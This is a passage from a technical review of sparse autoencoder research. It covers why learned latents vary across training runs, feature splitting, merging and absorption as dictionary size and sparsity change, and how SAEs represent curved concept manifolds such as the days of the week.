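### Different directions in a shared region

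A latent may fail to reappear because the new run missed something, or because it described the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose several features lie in one plane. One run might learn decoder directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. With positive weights, either set can rebuild any vector in the plane using at most two latents. But the nearest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5, so no latent counts as shared even though both runs describe the same plane.

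Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability is of this kind, and they give three pieces of evidence. The first is that the decoder directions of unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable latents. Their effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions they spread over, was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80–81% for stable ones, after adjusting for group size.

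The second compares SAEs from different runs. The researchers took the few directions that best summarise one SAE's unstable latents and measured how much of another SAE's unstable latents they capture. The directions captured almost as much in the other SAE as in the one they came from.

The third is a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their decoder directions alone. It worked about equally well on other SAEs, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of around 0.7. Calling every latent unstable would score about 0.2.

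This is good evidence that unstable latents come from the same part of activation space in every run. But that part has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions, and a random vector would have around 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large. Sharing such a subspace is therefore a much weaker form of agreement than sharing a plane.

The results would also make sense if the network has a separate feature for each of thousands of word beginnings and the dictionary has room for only some of them. Each run might then learn a different selection, with "Tor" in one SAE and "Tro" in another. The unstable latents would still be rare, describe spelling and lie in a shared region, but each could correspond to a real feature, and combining runs would gradually reveal the full set. If the runs instead learned different directions for the same information, combining them would only add more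 alternatives.

### The rank-2 test

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions to check that a shared region can produce instability. Eighty features had directions in general position, and the other 20 lay in a single plane, a subspace of rank 2. Each data point was the sum of eight features, all at strength 1. A code that uses two or more of the 20 features need not be unique, as with the three atoms in a plane.

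SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 had only about a 0.25 probability of reappearing and matched the true directions poorly. But together, these latents spanned fewer dimensions than the rest, and their subspaces were more similar across seeds than chance would predict. The pattern was the same at other ranks and levels of sparsity.

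0.25 does not quite fit the simple picture of latents rotating within a plane. At a threshold of 0.7, one direction matches about a quarter of all directions in its plane. If another run had 20 latents spread around the plane, almost any direction in it would have a match. So the learned latents probably either bunched together or mixed in parts of features from outside the plane.

The researchers partly recovered the 20 features from data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active. They added that latent's decoder direction to the reconstruction error and clustered the resulting vectors. This shows that the data still contained information about the individual features. But the method requires knowing how many features there are, and putting the recovered directions back into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

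The test shows that low-rank features are enough to cause instability. It can't show that they are the cause in GPT-2, where the region has hundreds of dimensions and nobody knows the true features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable latents may have other origins. One possibility is concepts arranged along curves, because an SAE can cover a curve with straight directions in many ways.

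### More training data helps up to a point

Gerasimov and colleagues also varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. More training therefore moves some latents from the middle group into the stable one, but the unstable group does not seem to disappear.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the early part of this range. They used Paulo and Belrose's rule to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, each with an SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the fraction of shared features rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. For SAEs with the L1 penalty, it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%.

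Reconstruction improved long before the latents settled. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were already within 0.01 of the reference on average. A researcher who checks only reconstruction could therefore stop training too early for the latents to settle. Even at 5 million tokens, the latents were not wholly unrelated across seeds. The encoder and decoder vectors gave the same partner for 67% of latents, although few of these pairs were close.

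These figures may overstate how well different seeds would agree. In two of the study's three example pairs of matched latents, the latents have the same index in both SAEs. With dictionaries of at least 16,384 latents, such matches are very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same weights.

Starting from the same seed can make SAEs more similar after training. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of their ordered SAEs on different datasets, and the average cosine between matched directions was much higher when both SAEs started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection used the same seed, which may explain why another group found matching latents in neighbouring layers.

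Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on random samples of different sizes converge to the same latents as the amount of data grows. However, the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it. If at least one of these assumptions fails, we would expect a plateau like the one at 8%. Paulo and Belrose attribute the plateau to the second assumption failing, because the SAE loss has many local minima where training can end up.

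### Matching latents by their effects

Some uses of an SAE don't require every training run to find the same directions. If the aim is to find where a network represents a shock wave, each run only needs to produce some latent that tracks it. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) took this approach in *PHYSSAE* with small networks that learn to solve differential equations. They trained three networks for each of six families of equations, then three SAEs on each network.

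In each SAE, they selected the latent whose activity correlated best with a physical quantity, such as the steepness of a wave. They then removed that latent's contribution from the network's last hidden layer,

h′ = h − α zₖ dₖ

where α sets how much of it to remove, and measured where the network's solution changed. The changes were 1.2 to 4.2 times more concentrated in space than when they removed components found by two older methods, principal and independent component analysis.

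A result like this could hold for every seed even if no decoder direction recurred, because it only requires each SAE to contain a latent with a localised effect. In these networks, localised effects follow largely from sparsity. The output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the change at each point is the latent's activity there multiplied by a constant, and a latent that is active only in a small region affects only that region. Since every SAE had the same sparsity penalty, localised effects would be likely to recur whatever the network had learned. The stronger evidence is that the selected latents also correlated with physical quantities, at up to 0.951, and for some of these quantities had more localised effects than comparable random latents.

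### What the remedies gain and cost

The simplest way to make dictionaries more stable is to change the loss. Besides the L1 penalty, Gerasimov and colleagues tried giving more weight to errors in directions in which activations vary little. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so the ordinary loss may leave them poorly determined. The new weighting reduced instability but also substantially reduced explained variance.

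Archetypal SAEs tie their decoder directions to typical points from the training data, so the directions depend less on the random seed. Fel and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and tested it on vision models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations, they could not reach competitive reconstruction.

Wang and colleagues train ordered SAEs so that the first latent reconstructs the data as well as it can alone, the first two as well as they can together, and so on through the dictionary. The method did very well on artificial data but had mixed results on Gemma 2 2B, where they trained SAEs with 4,096 latents from nine seeds. The first thousand or so latents agreed across seeds better than in a comparable Matryoshka SAE, but the later ones agreed less well, and the average over the whole dictionary was lower. Later latents belong to fewer of the groups trained to reconstruct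 the data, so they probably receive less training. The method also needs more computation and reconstructed the data slightly less accurately. It therefore suits someone who needs a small, reproducible set of the most important latents.

Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The decoder directions have a fixed length, so in practice the penalty acts only on the encoder. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, it raised the fraction of live latents shared across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. The baseline is far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in a somewhat larger Pythia model, so the gain might be smaller for SAEs that already agree more without the penalty.

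The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents. In the SAEs with 40 active latents, the number still alive fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents rose only from under 330 to about 600, so much of the improvement in the percentage came from the smaller total. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they did not train one to compare.

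They also report that steering with single latents succeeded about twice as often, in 13.0% of attempts compared with 6.3%. This comparison excludes 115 of the 300 surviving latents sampled, because they had no valid label. Counting those as failures would lower the 13.0% success rate to 8%.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from many runs without changing how each SAE trains. They removed near-copies and kept the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. They then initialized a new SAE with these directions and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its labels were slightly more accurate, averaging 0.850 compared with 0.818, but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier can detect.

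Most of the compute goes to training the source SAEs, each on a billion tokens, although a modest number of SAEs was enough. Some of the selected latents became less reproducible during the brief final training, which suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction. Pooling selects latents that reappear across runs, so it also keeps any errors that all the runs share.

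## What changes with dictionary size and sparsity

Before training an SAE, researchers choose how many latents it will have and how many can be active at once. Both choices affect what the latents represent. A larger dictionary can include latents for things that a smaller one misses, but it may also split the smaller one's latents into narrower ones, combine them, or leave gaps in where they are active.

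### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three latents took its place, which researchers call feature splitting. One responded to letters in base64 text, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

A small example shows why splitting the latent helps. Suppose the activation vector of every base64 token has a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 0.5 that depends on which of the three kinds the token is. The three possible second parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. If the kinds are equally common, a single latent can at best reproduce their average, which leaves 13% of the squared length unexplained. Three latents leave no error, and still only one is active on each token. The new directions have a cosine of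 0.8 with each other and 0.93 with the old one, so they form a tight cluster around it.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B and found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L", which together still cover the letter. They trained classifiers on the most useful latents for each letter and counted a split whenever adding one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Sparser SAEs had more splits. Concepts that lie along curves can also cause splitting.

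### Several latents merge into combinations

Leask and colleagues illustrate merging with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that a blue square activates only one.

As with "animal" and "dog", two perpendicular parts of strength 1 have an L1 penalty of 2 as separate latents but only 1.41 as one merged latent. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but merging frees one of its k active latents to represent something else. The nine latents contain no information that the six lack.

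Three attributes with ten values each need 30 latents if each value has its own, but 1,000 if each combination does, so merging is mostly an option for large dictionaries. A combined latent also fixes the proportions of its parts. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" only 0.5, a "blue square" latent that weights them equally leaves 10% of the squared length unexplained. Merging therefore works best for features that always occur in the same proportion.

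### A general latent stops responding to special cases

Absorption affects pairs of features in which one implies the other, as in the earlier example of "dog" and "animal". The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" latent and leave its general "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. This gives the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two.

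Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when present. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four features when they occurred independently.

The researchers then made the second feature occur only together with the first, still on 5% of inputs. The first latent kept the right direction but became inactive whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent learned the sum of both directions. This lowered the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25. The first feature is still present whenever the first latent is active, but the latent is inactive on a fifth of the inputs that contain that feature.

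| | Before | After | Number of latents | Active on one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "base64" | Base64 letters, digits and encoded text | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Merging | Three colours and three shapes | Nine coloured shapes | 6 → 9 | 2 → 1 |
| Absorption | "starts with S" and "short" | "starts with S, except 'short'" and "'short', which starts with S" | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |

Unlike splitting and merging, absorption needs no extra latents, so it can occur in a dictionary of any size.

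### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in real models because anyone can check the answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at the new word. They compared each probe with the most similar latent in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

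No SAE did as well as the probes. In sparse SAEs, the letter latents were seldom active on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones. In less sparse SAEs, they missed fewer of the right tokens but were active on more of the wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, although it varied by letter.

In one SAE, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's cosine. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

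Removing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. Once the probe's direction was taken out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the spelling information.

Chanin and colleagues then automated the search. They looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of the letter's main latents were inactive. They counted such a token as a case of absorption if removing one latent affected the model's answer much more than removing any other, and if that latent's cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

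Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and smaller sets they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider or sparser SAEs had higher rates. They think their metric underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or the general latent is only weakly active.

However, the cosine requirement is very loose. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, about one in nine random directions would meet it. The metric also leaves out the step that made the "short" example convincing, removing the probe's direction, so some of the cases it counts may affect spelling in another way.

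Absorption is a particular problem when a latent is used as an alarm. A latent for deception might be correct every time it is active and still miss whole categories of deception that have their own latents. Checking only the examples that activate it most would not reveal these misses.

### Does a larger dictionary add information?

A larger SAE reconstructs activations better, but its extra latents might only describe the same information more finely. Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call stitching, in which they add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, they call the latent *novel*, because it supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, they call it a *reconstruction latent*, because it duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. Testing every combination would take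 too long, so they count a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with twice as many latents as the last, from 768 to 98,304. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel, meaning they had no close match in the smallest. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Adding the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, about half of the improvement from doubling the dictionary.

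When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a match, so ordinary variation between SAEs explains only a small part of the 43%. The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The first doubling of dictionary size reduced reconstruction error by 18% and the last by 6%, so even the 49,152-latent SAE left out something that a larger one could reconstruct. It is still an open question whether an SAE of any size would be complete.

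To exchange reconstruction latents, Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two SAEs when their cosine similarity was above the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a unit. This usually reduced the number of active latents. Some latents in the larger SAE were linked to several in the smaller one, as we would expect if they were combinations of those latents.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

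A canonical set of units would also have to be atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller parts. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained it on the directions from their SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts with labels such as scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. The Android latent split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Many of the parts resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

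They also showed GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, which would usually concern unrelated topics.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. That is far more than four parts could explain if the directions were random, so many latents share components. But the other 45% may include whatever is specific to Einstein, since a sum of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" would describe Max Planck just as well.

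These results are strong evidence that the latents of a large SAE are often not atomic, but weaker evidence about the network's own features. GPT-2 might have a separate "Einstein" feature that the SAE has combined with "scientist" through absorption. Or its "Einstein" feature might lie close to "scientist" because related things have similar directions in the network. A meta-SAE would find shared parts in both cases.

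Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique, complete and atomic set of features, and they advise choosing a size by trying several on the task at hand. When they tested how accurately the best single latent from each dictionary classified text, the size that did best differed between datasets.

### The case that larger dictionaries recover atoms

Peng and colleagues argue that the changes with dictionary size are compatible with a fixed set of atomic features. Their uniqueness theorem applies to dictionaries that reconstruct activations exactly. A second result, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to do so.

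Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which atom i is active, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. For an SAE with m latents, let T(m) be the sum of pᵢ over all atoms after the first m. Then the SAE recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of either dictionary. An SAE could keep the m most common atoms and ignore the rest, which would give an error at most proportional to T(m). Getting atom i wrong adds an error roughly proportional to pᵢ. If pᵢ is large enough compared with T(m), an SAE that makes this mistake cannot have a loss close to the best possible. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the condition covers more and more atoms.

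The result assumes that the atoms exist, that the SAE uses the right sparsity, and that training reaches a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. It also requires that no atom occurs only when another does, and that the strengths of active atoms vary freely.

Even then, the guarantee covers relatively few atoms. If the frequency of atom i is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the number of atoms covered grows only with the square root of m. With 4,096 latents, the guarantee would cover about 64 atoms even if C were as low as 1. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered a much larger share, and Peng and colleagues expect that someone could prove a stronger result.

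A further theorem allows hierarchies, such as atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog" where "pet" is present whenever either of the others is. An SAE with one latent learns a blend that is active on all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", so no latent is active on both cats and dogs. With three, it can have one for each atom. A general concept could therefore disappear at medium dictionary sizes and return at large ones. The returning latent is active on the right inputs, but the directions of "cat" and "dog" are still not fully determined.

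A third latent reduces the error only if strengths vary freely, so that "pet" can be strong when "cat" is weak. If "pet" and "cat" always have the same strength, the two combined latents already reconstruct every input exactly. Chanin and colleagues fixed all strengths at 1 in their artificial data. If "starts with S" always has the same strength on the word "short", undoing the absorption would not lower the training loss just because the dictionary is larger.

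### Three tests on text-embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector for tasks such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors of about 90 million texts, and allowed more active latents in the larger SAEs.

They first checked whether latents in a small SAE reappear in all the larger ones. With one-to-one pairing and a cosine threshold of 0.7, 72.6% of the latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE had a match at every larger size. For Nemotron, the figure was 69.4%. The share was lower at the other sizes for which they gave exact figures. The table shows the Gemini results and what happened when they changed the seed or raised k to 128.

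| Latents | k | Matched with a new seed | Matched with k = 128 | Matched at every larger size | Same, starting from the SAE with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At 32,768 latents, almost as many latents reappeared at every larger size as reappeared after retraining with a new seed, so increasing the size lost few more latents than retraining alone would have. But nearly half of the latents at this size did not reappear with a new seed.

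A cosine threshold of 0.7 can also hide splitting. In the base64 example, each of the three narrower latents had a cosine of 0.93 with the original, so any of them would count as the same latent. Comparing activity is stricter, because a latent that covers only a third of the original's inputs has a correlation of about 0.58 with it. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.7, 60% of the latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE and 66% in the Nemotron one reappeared at every larger size. Splitting into three or more equal parts therefore can't explain most of the result.

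The theory also predicts that common latents reappear most reliably, and they did. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, when a latent that reappeared at every larger size was randomly paired with one that didn't, the one that reappeared was more common 80–92% of the time.

The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different data should share latents. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, and any two SAEs shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the overlap was at most 15% and typically 1%, but this is a weak baseline because principal components can rotate freely when their variances are similar. Eight of the ten pairs of collections had some data in common. SAEs trained on the other two pairs still shared at least 26% of their directions, which is hard to explain if each SAE only learns its own summary of the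 data.

For the third prediction, the researchers used hierarchies with known answers, including word beginnings, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of living things. For each category, they chose the single latent that best detected it and tested it on new examples. Average F1 was highest at one of the two largest dictionary sizes for both general and specific categories. Some improvement was likely regardless of the explanation, because a larger dictionary has more latents to choose from.

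In the Gemini SAEs, a general latent for words that begin with "a" mostly disappeared as dictionary size grew, then returned. In the smallest SAE, the best latent for "a" was active on 96% of words that begin with "ab" and 88% of those that begin with "ap". At 2,048 latents, these figures fell to 24% and 34%, and separate latents covered the narrower groups. At 131,072 latents, the figures rose to 95% and 93%.

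However, the largest SAE had 128 active latents, while the two smaller ones had 32. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues retrained smaller SAEs with 128 active latents. This suggests that the general concept was lost because too few latents could be active, and that allowing more active latents may matter more than enlarging the dictionary.

All three results come from embedding models, whereas Leask and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues studied internal layers of models that generate text. A vector that summarises a whole passage may have a simpler structure than one that also helps predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing internal layers next.

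### When the sparsity is wrong

In the example with colours and shapes, every input has two active features. If an SAE can use only one latent per input, six latents for the individual colours and shapes leave half of the squared length unexplained, while nine latents for their combinations leave none. So if k is below the true number of active features, an SAE has to merge features to reconstruct its inputs well. If k is too high, rival dictionaries become possible, as with "tree" and "sidewalk", where one extra active latent was enough.

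Peng and colleagues varied k in simulations where exactly eight atoms were active on each input. Small errors in k had little effect on recovery, but recovery was worse when k was far too low. In that case, many directions still reappeared in larger dictionaries, but the matching latents were often active on different inputs, which comparing directions alone would not have shown.

In a real network, nobody knows the right value of k. According to Peng and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) showed that a wrong k makes the learned directions more similar to each other, and suggested choosing a k that keeps them close to perpendicular. Among the Gemini latents for "a" and its two-letter beginnings, the median cosine was 0.14 with 32,768 latents and k = 64, and 0.008 with 131,072 latents and k = 128. This rule would be misleading if the network itself gives related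 features similar directions.

Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio have similar directions, which might mean that all three include the same "San Francisco" atom because the SAE was too sparse. Retraining the SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would be a good test.

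Sparsity might also explain some of the merging that Leask and colleagues found. Their SAEs had between 35 and 44 active latents on average, even as the dictionary grew 128-fold. If GPT-2 uses more features than that at once, the "Einstein" latent could combine several features because the SAE had too few active latents to represent each one separately.

Allowing more active latents has sometimes made dictionaries less consistent. It made the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 less stable. In the Gemini SAEs, raising k to 128 also reduced the share of latents that reappeared at every larger dictionary size. This may be because a high k suits only a large dictionary, since a small one has too few latents to fill the extra places. If so, researchers would have to tune size and sparsity together.

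### What Matryoshka SAEs fix

Matryoshka SAEs make absorption costly, because their loss adds up the errors of all the nested groups of latents:

L = Σ_g ‖x − x̂_g‖²

where x̂_g is the reconstruction from the latents in group g alone. Suppose that the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent, while the "short" latent belongs only to a larger group. Both features are perpendicular and have strength 1. If the general latent is active on "short", the small group misses only the part specific to the word, which gives an error of 1. If the general latent is inactive because the "short" latent has absorbed its direction, the small group misses both parts and has an error of 2. The larger group reconstructs the input exactly in both cases, so absorption now increases the total loss.

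Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced the design in 2025 and reported less absorption than in standard SAEs, with slightly worse reconstruction. The design protects against absorption only between latents in different groups. If both latents are in the smallest group, the error is the same with or without absorption.

The design can also distort the latents' directions. In the "pet", "cat" and "dog" example with strengths of 1, the small group might have room for only the "pet" latent. If that latent has exactly the right direction, the small group's error is 1 on every cat or dog. If it instead reconstructs "pet" plus half of "cat" and half of "dog", the error is only 0.5. The larger group can then make the reconstruction exact by adding one latent along "cat minus dog" and another in the opposite direction.

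All three latents would be active on the right inputs, so their labels would look correct. But the "pet" latent would have a cosine of only 0.82 with the true "pet" direction, and the "cat" latent only 0.71 with the true "cat" direction. Steering a model with the "cat" latent would also suppress "dog". Peng and colleagues think that large ordinary SAEs with the right sparsity could reduce the need for such designs.

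## Concepts spread over curves and surfaces

A single direction suits a property that only gets stronger or weaker, but not the days of the week. Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday, and the seven days cannot be placed in order on a straight line with every pair of neighbours equally far apart. Colours vary in both hue and lightness, so they need at least two numbers. If a network represents such similarities as distances, the values of one concept lie along a curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a concept manifold. An SAE can describe this manifold only with straight directions.

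### Evidence for a circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes by grouping SAE latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarities. They then rebuilt activation vectors from only one group's latents and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

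Any two unrelated features can be plotted in two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for features that are truly two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other and are usually both nonzero. They scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents for irreducibility, and the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

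To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has a similar circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about what guessing would get, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

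### Steering along the curve

If the model uses the curve, moving an activation vector along it should change the output gradually. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. For weekdays, they averaged the activation vectors from questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven resulting centroids. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

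Moving from Tuesday to Friday along the curve took the model's most likely answer through Wednesday and Thursday. Along a straight line, the probability instead jumped between days that are not neighbours. Halfway along some of the straight lines, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single value of the concept.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 51.4° apart. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, which is equally far from every day, while the line from Monday to Tuesday stays at least 0.90 away. The straight line and the arc between two days end at the same centroid, so following the curve only matters when stopping partway.

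Ages also lie on a curve, although age is a single quantity. Wurgaft and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between the distance separating ages along the curve and how much the model's output distributions differed. With straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.36.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found more such shapes at layer 19 of the same model. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl. Moving between centroids for different temperatures smoothly changed the model's words for the weather, which ranged from "freezing" to "burning".

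### Seven days and several correct dictionaries

Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at 51.4° and so on. Four latents at right angles, like the arms of a cross, can reconstruct all of them. Each day falls between two neighbouring arms, d₁ and d₂. If it is at an angle α from d₁, then

x = cos α · d₁ + sin α · d₂

Both weights are positive, so an ordinary SAE can use them, and exactly two latents are active. The same formula works if we turn the cross to any other angle, unless an arm points straight at a day, which then needs only one latent.

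Seven latents, one for each day, also reconstruct every day exactly, with only one active at a time.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active on each day | Days that activate each latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross with an arm at 16° | 4 | 2 | Sun–Wed, Tue–Thu, Thu–Sat, Fri–Mon |
| The same cross turned by 45° | 4 | 2 | Mon–Wed, Wed–Fri, Thu–Sun, Sat–Tue |
| One latent per day | 7 | 1 | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |

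All three dictionaries are valid descriptions of the same points, but only the last consists of concepts people have names for. In the first cross, the latent for Friday to Monday is strongest on Saturday and Sunday, so a researcher might label it "weekend". After the 45° turn, one of the two nearest latents is strongest on Sunday and Monday, so the label no longer fits.

The L1 penalty is nearly the same for all the crosses, because the two weights add up to about 1.27 on average and this varies by less than 1% with the cross's angle. The penalty is lower for the seven latents, for which the sum is 1. But they take up three more places in the dictionary, which an SAE with little room might use for something else.

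The usual comparison between training runs can also miss this ambiguity. After a 45° rotation, each arm has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its nearest counterpart, just above the common threshold of 0.7. A comparison of decoder directions would therefore count all four latents as recovered, even though they respond to different sets of days.

### How finely does an SAE divide a curve?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a continuous circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent covered a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly. It kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

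A large SAE might use its extra latents to divide common curves ever more finely, and so miss rare features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold that could absorb any number of latents, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

But the problem largely disappeared when the distance from the centre varied as well as the angle. The loss then stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis, which for a circle gives the four-armed cross. Engels and colleagues found this kind of variation in GPT-2, where the weekday points look more like a cone than a circle because the feature varies in strength.

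The result does not show that an SAE would use the cross for weekdays, because seven separate days are not a continuous circle. One latent per day still fits the days exactly if their strength varies. Fine division should produce many latents with nearly identical directions. Michaud and colleagues also looked for these in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B but found few, and the nearest neighbours of the most extreme cases they checked were never active. They leave open whether real SAEs waste many latents in this way.

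### When a group of latents captures a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear representation hypothesis to curves and surfaces. In their model, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds, an activation vector is

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(mᵢ)

where the sum runs over the few manifolds present in the input. Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, such as "Wednesday" on the weekday circle, and fᵢ maps that position to a vector in activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this becomes the earlier weighted sum of directions. The researchers use the model to make precise definitions and do not claim that real networks follow it.

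Let k be the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains a manifold. For a circle, k is 2, although a single angle gives the position. An SAE captures the manifold to within an error ε if there is one fixed group G of at most k latents for which

‖x − Σᵢ∈G zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

at every point x on the manifold. The latents in the group then work like coordinates, and their values change as x moves.

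Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from accurate reconstruction if k decoder directions span the manifold's space and the dictionary's mutual coherence μ satisfies

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

This is a rearranged form of the earlier coherence condition for a unique code. It applies to the whole dictionary, so a single pair of near-copies violates it. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search for the best code, which can use negative weights.

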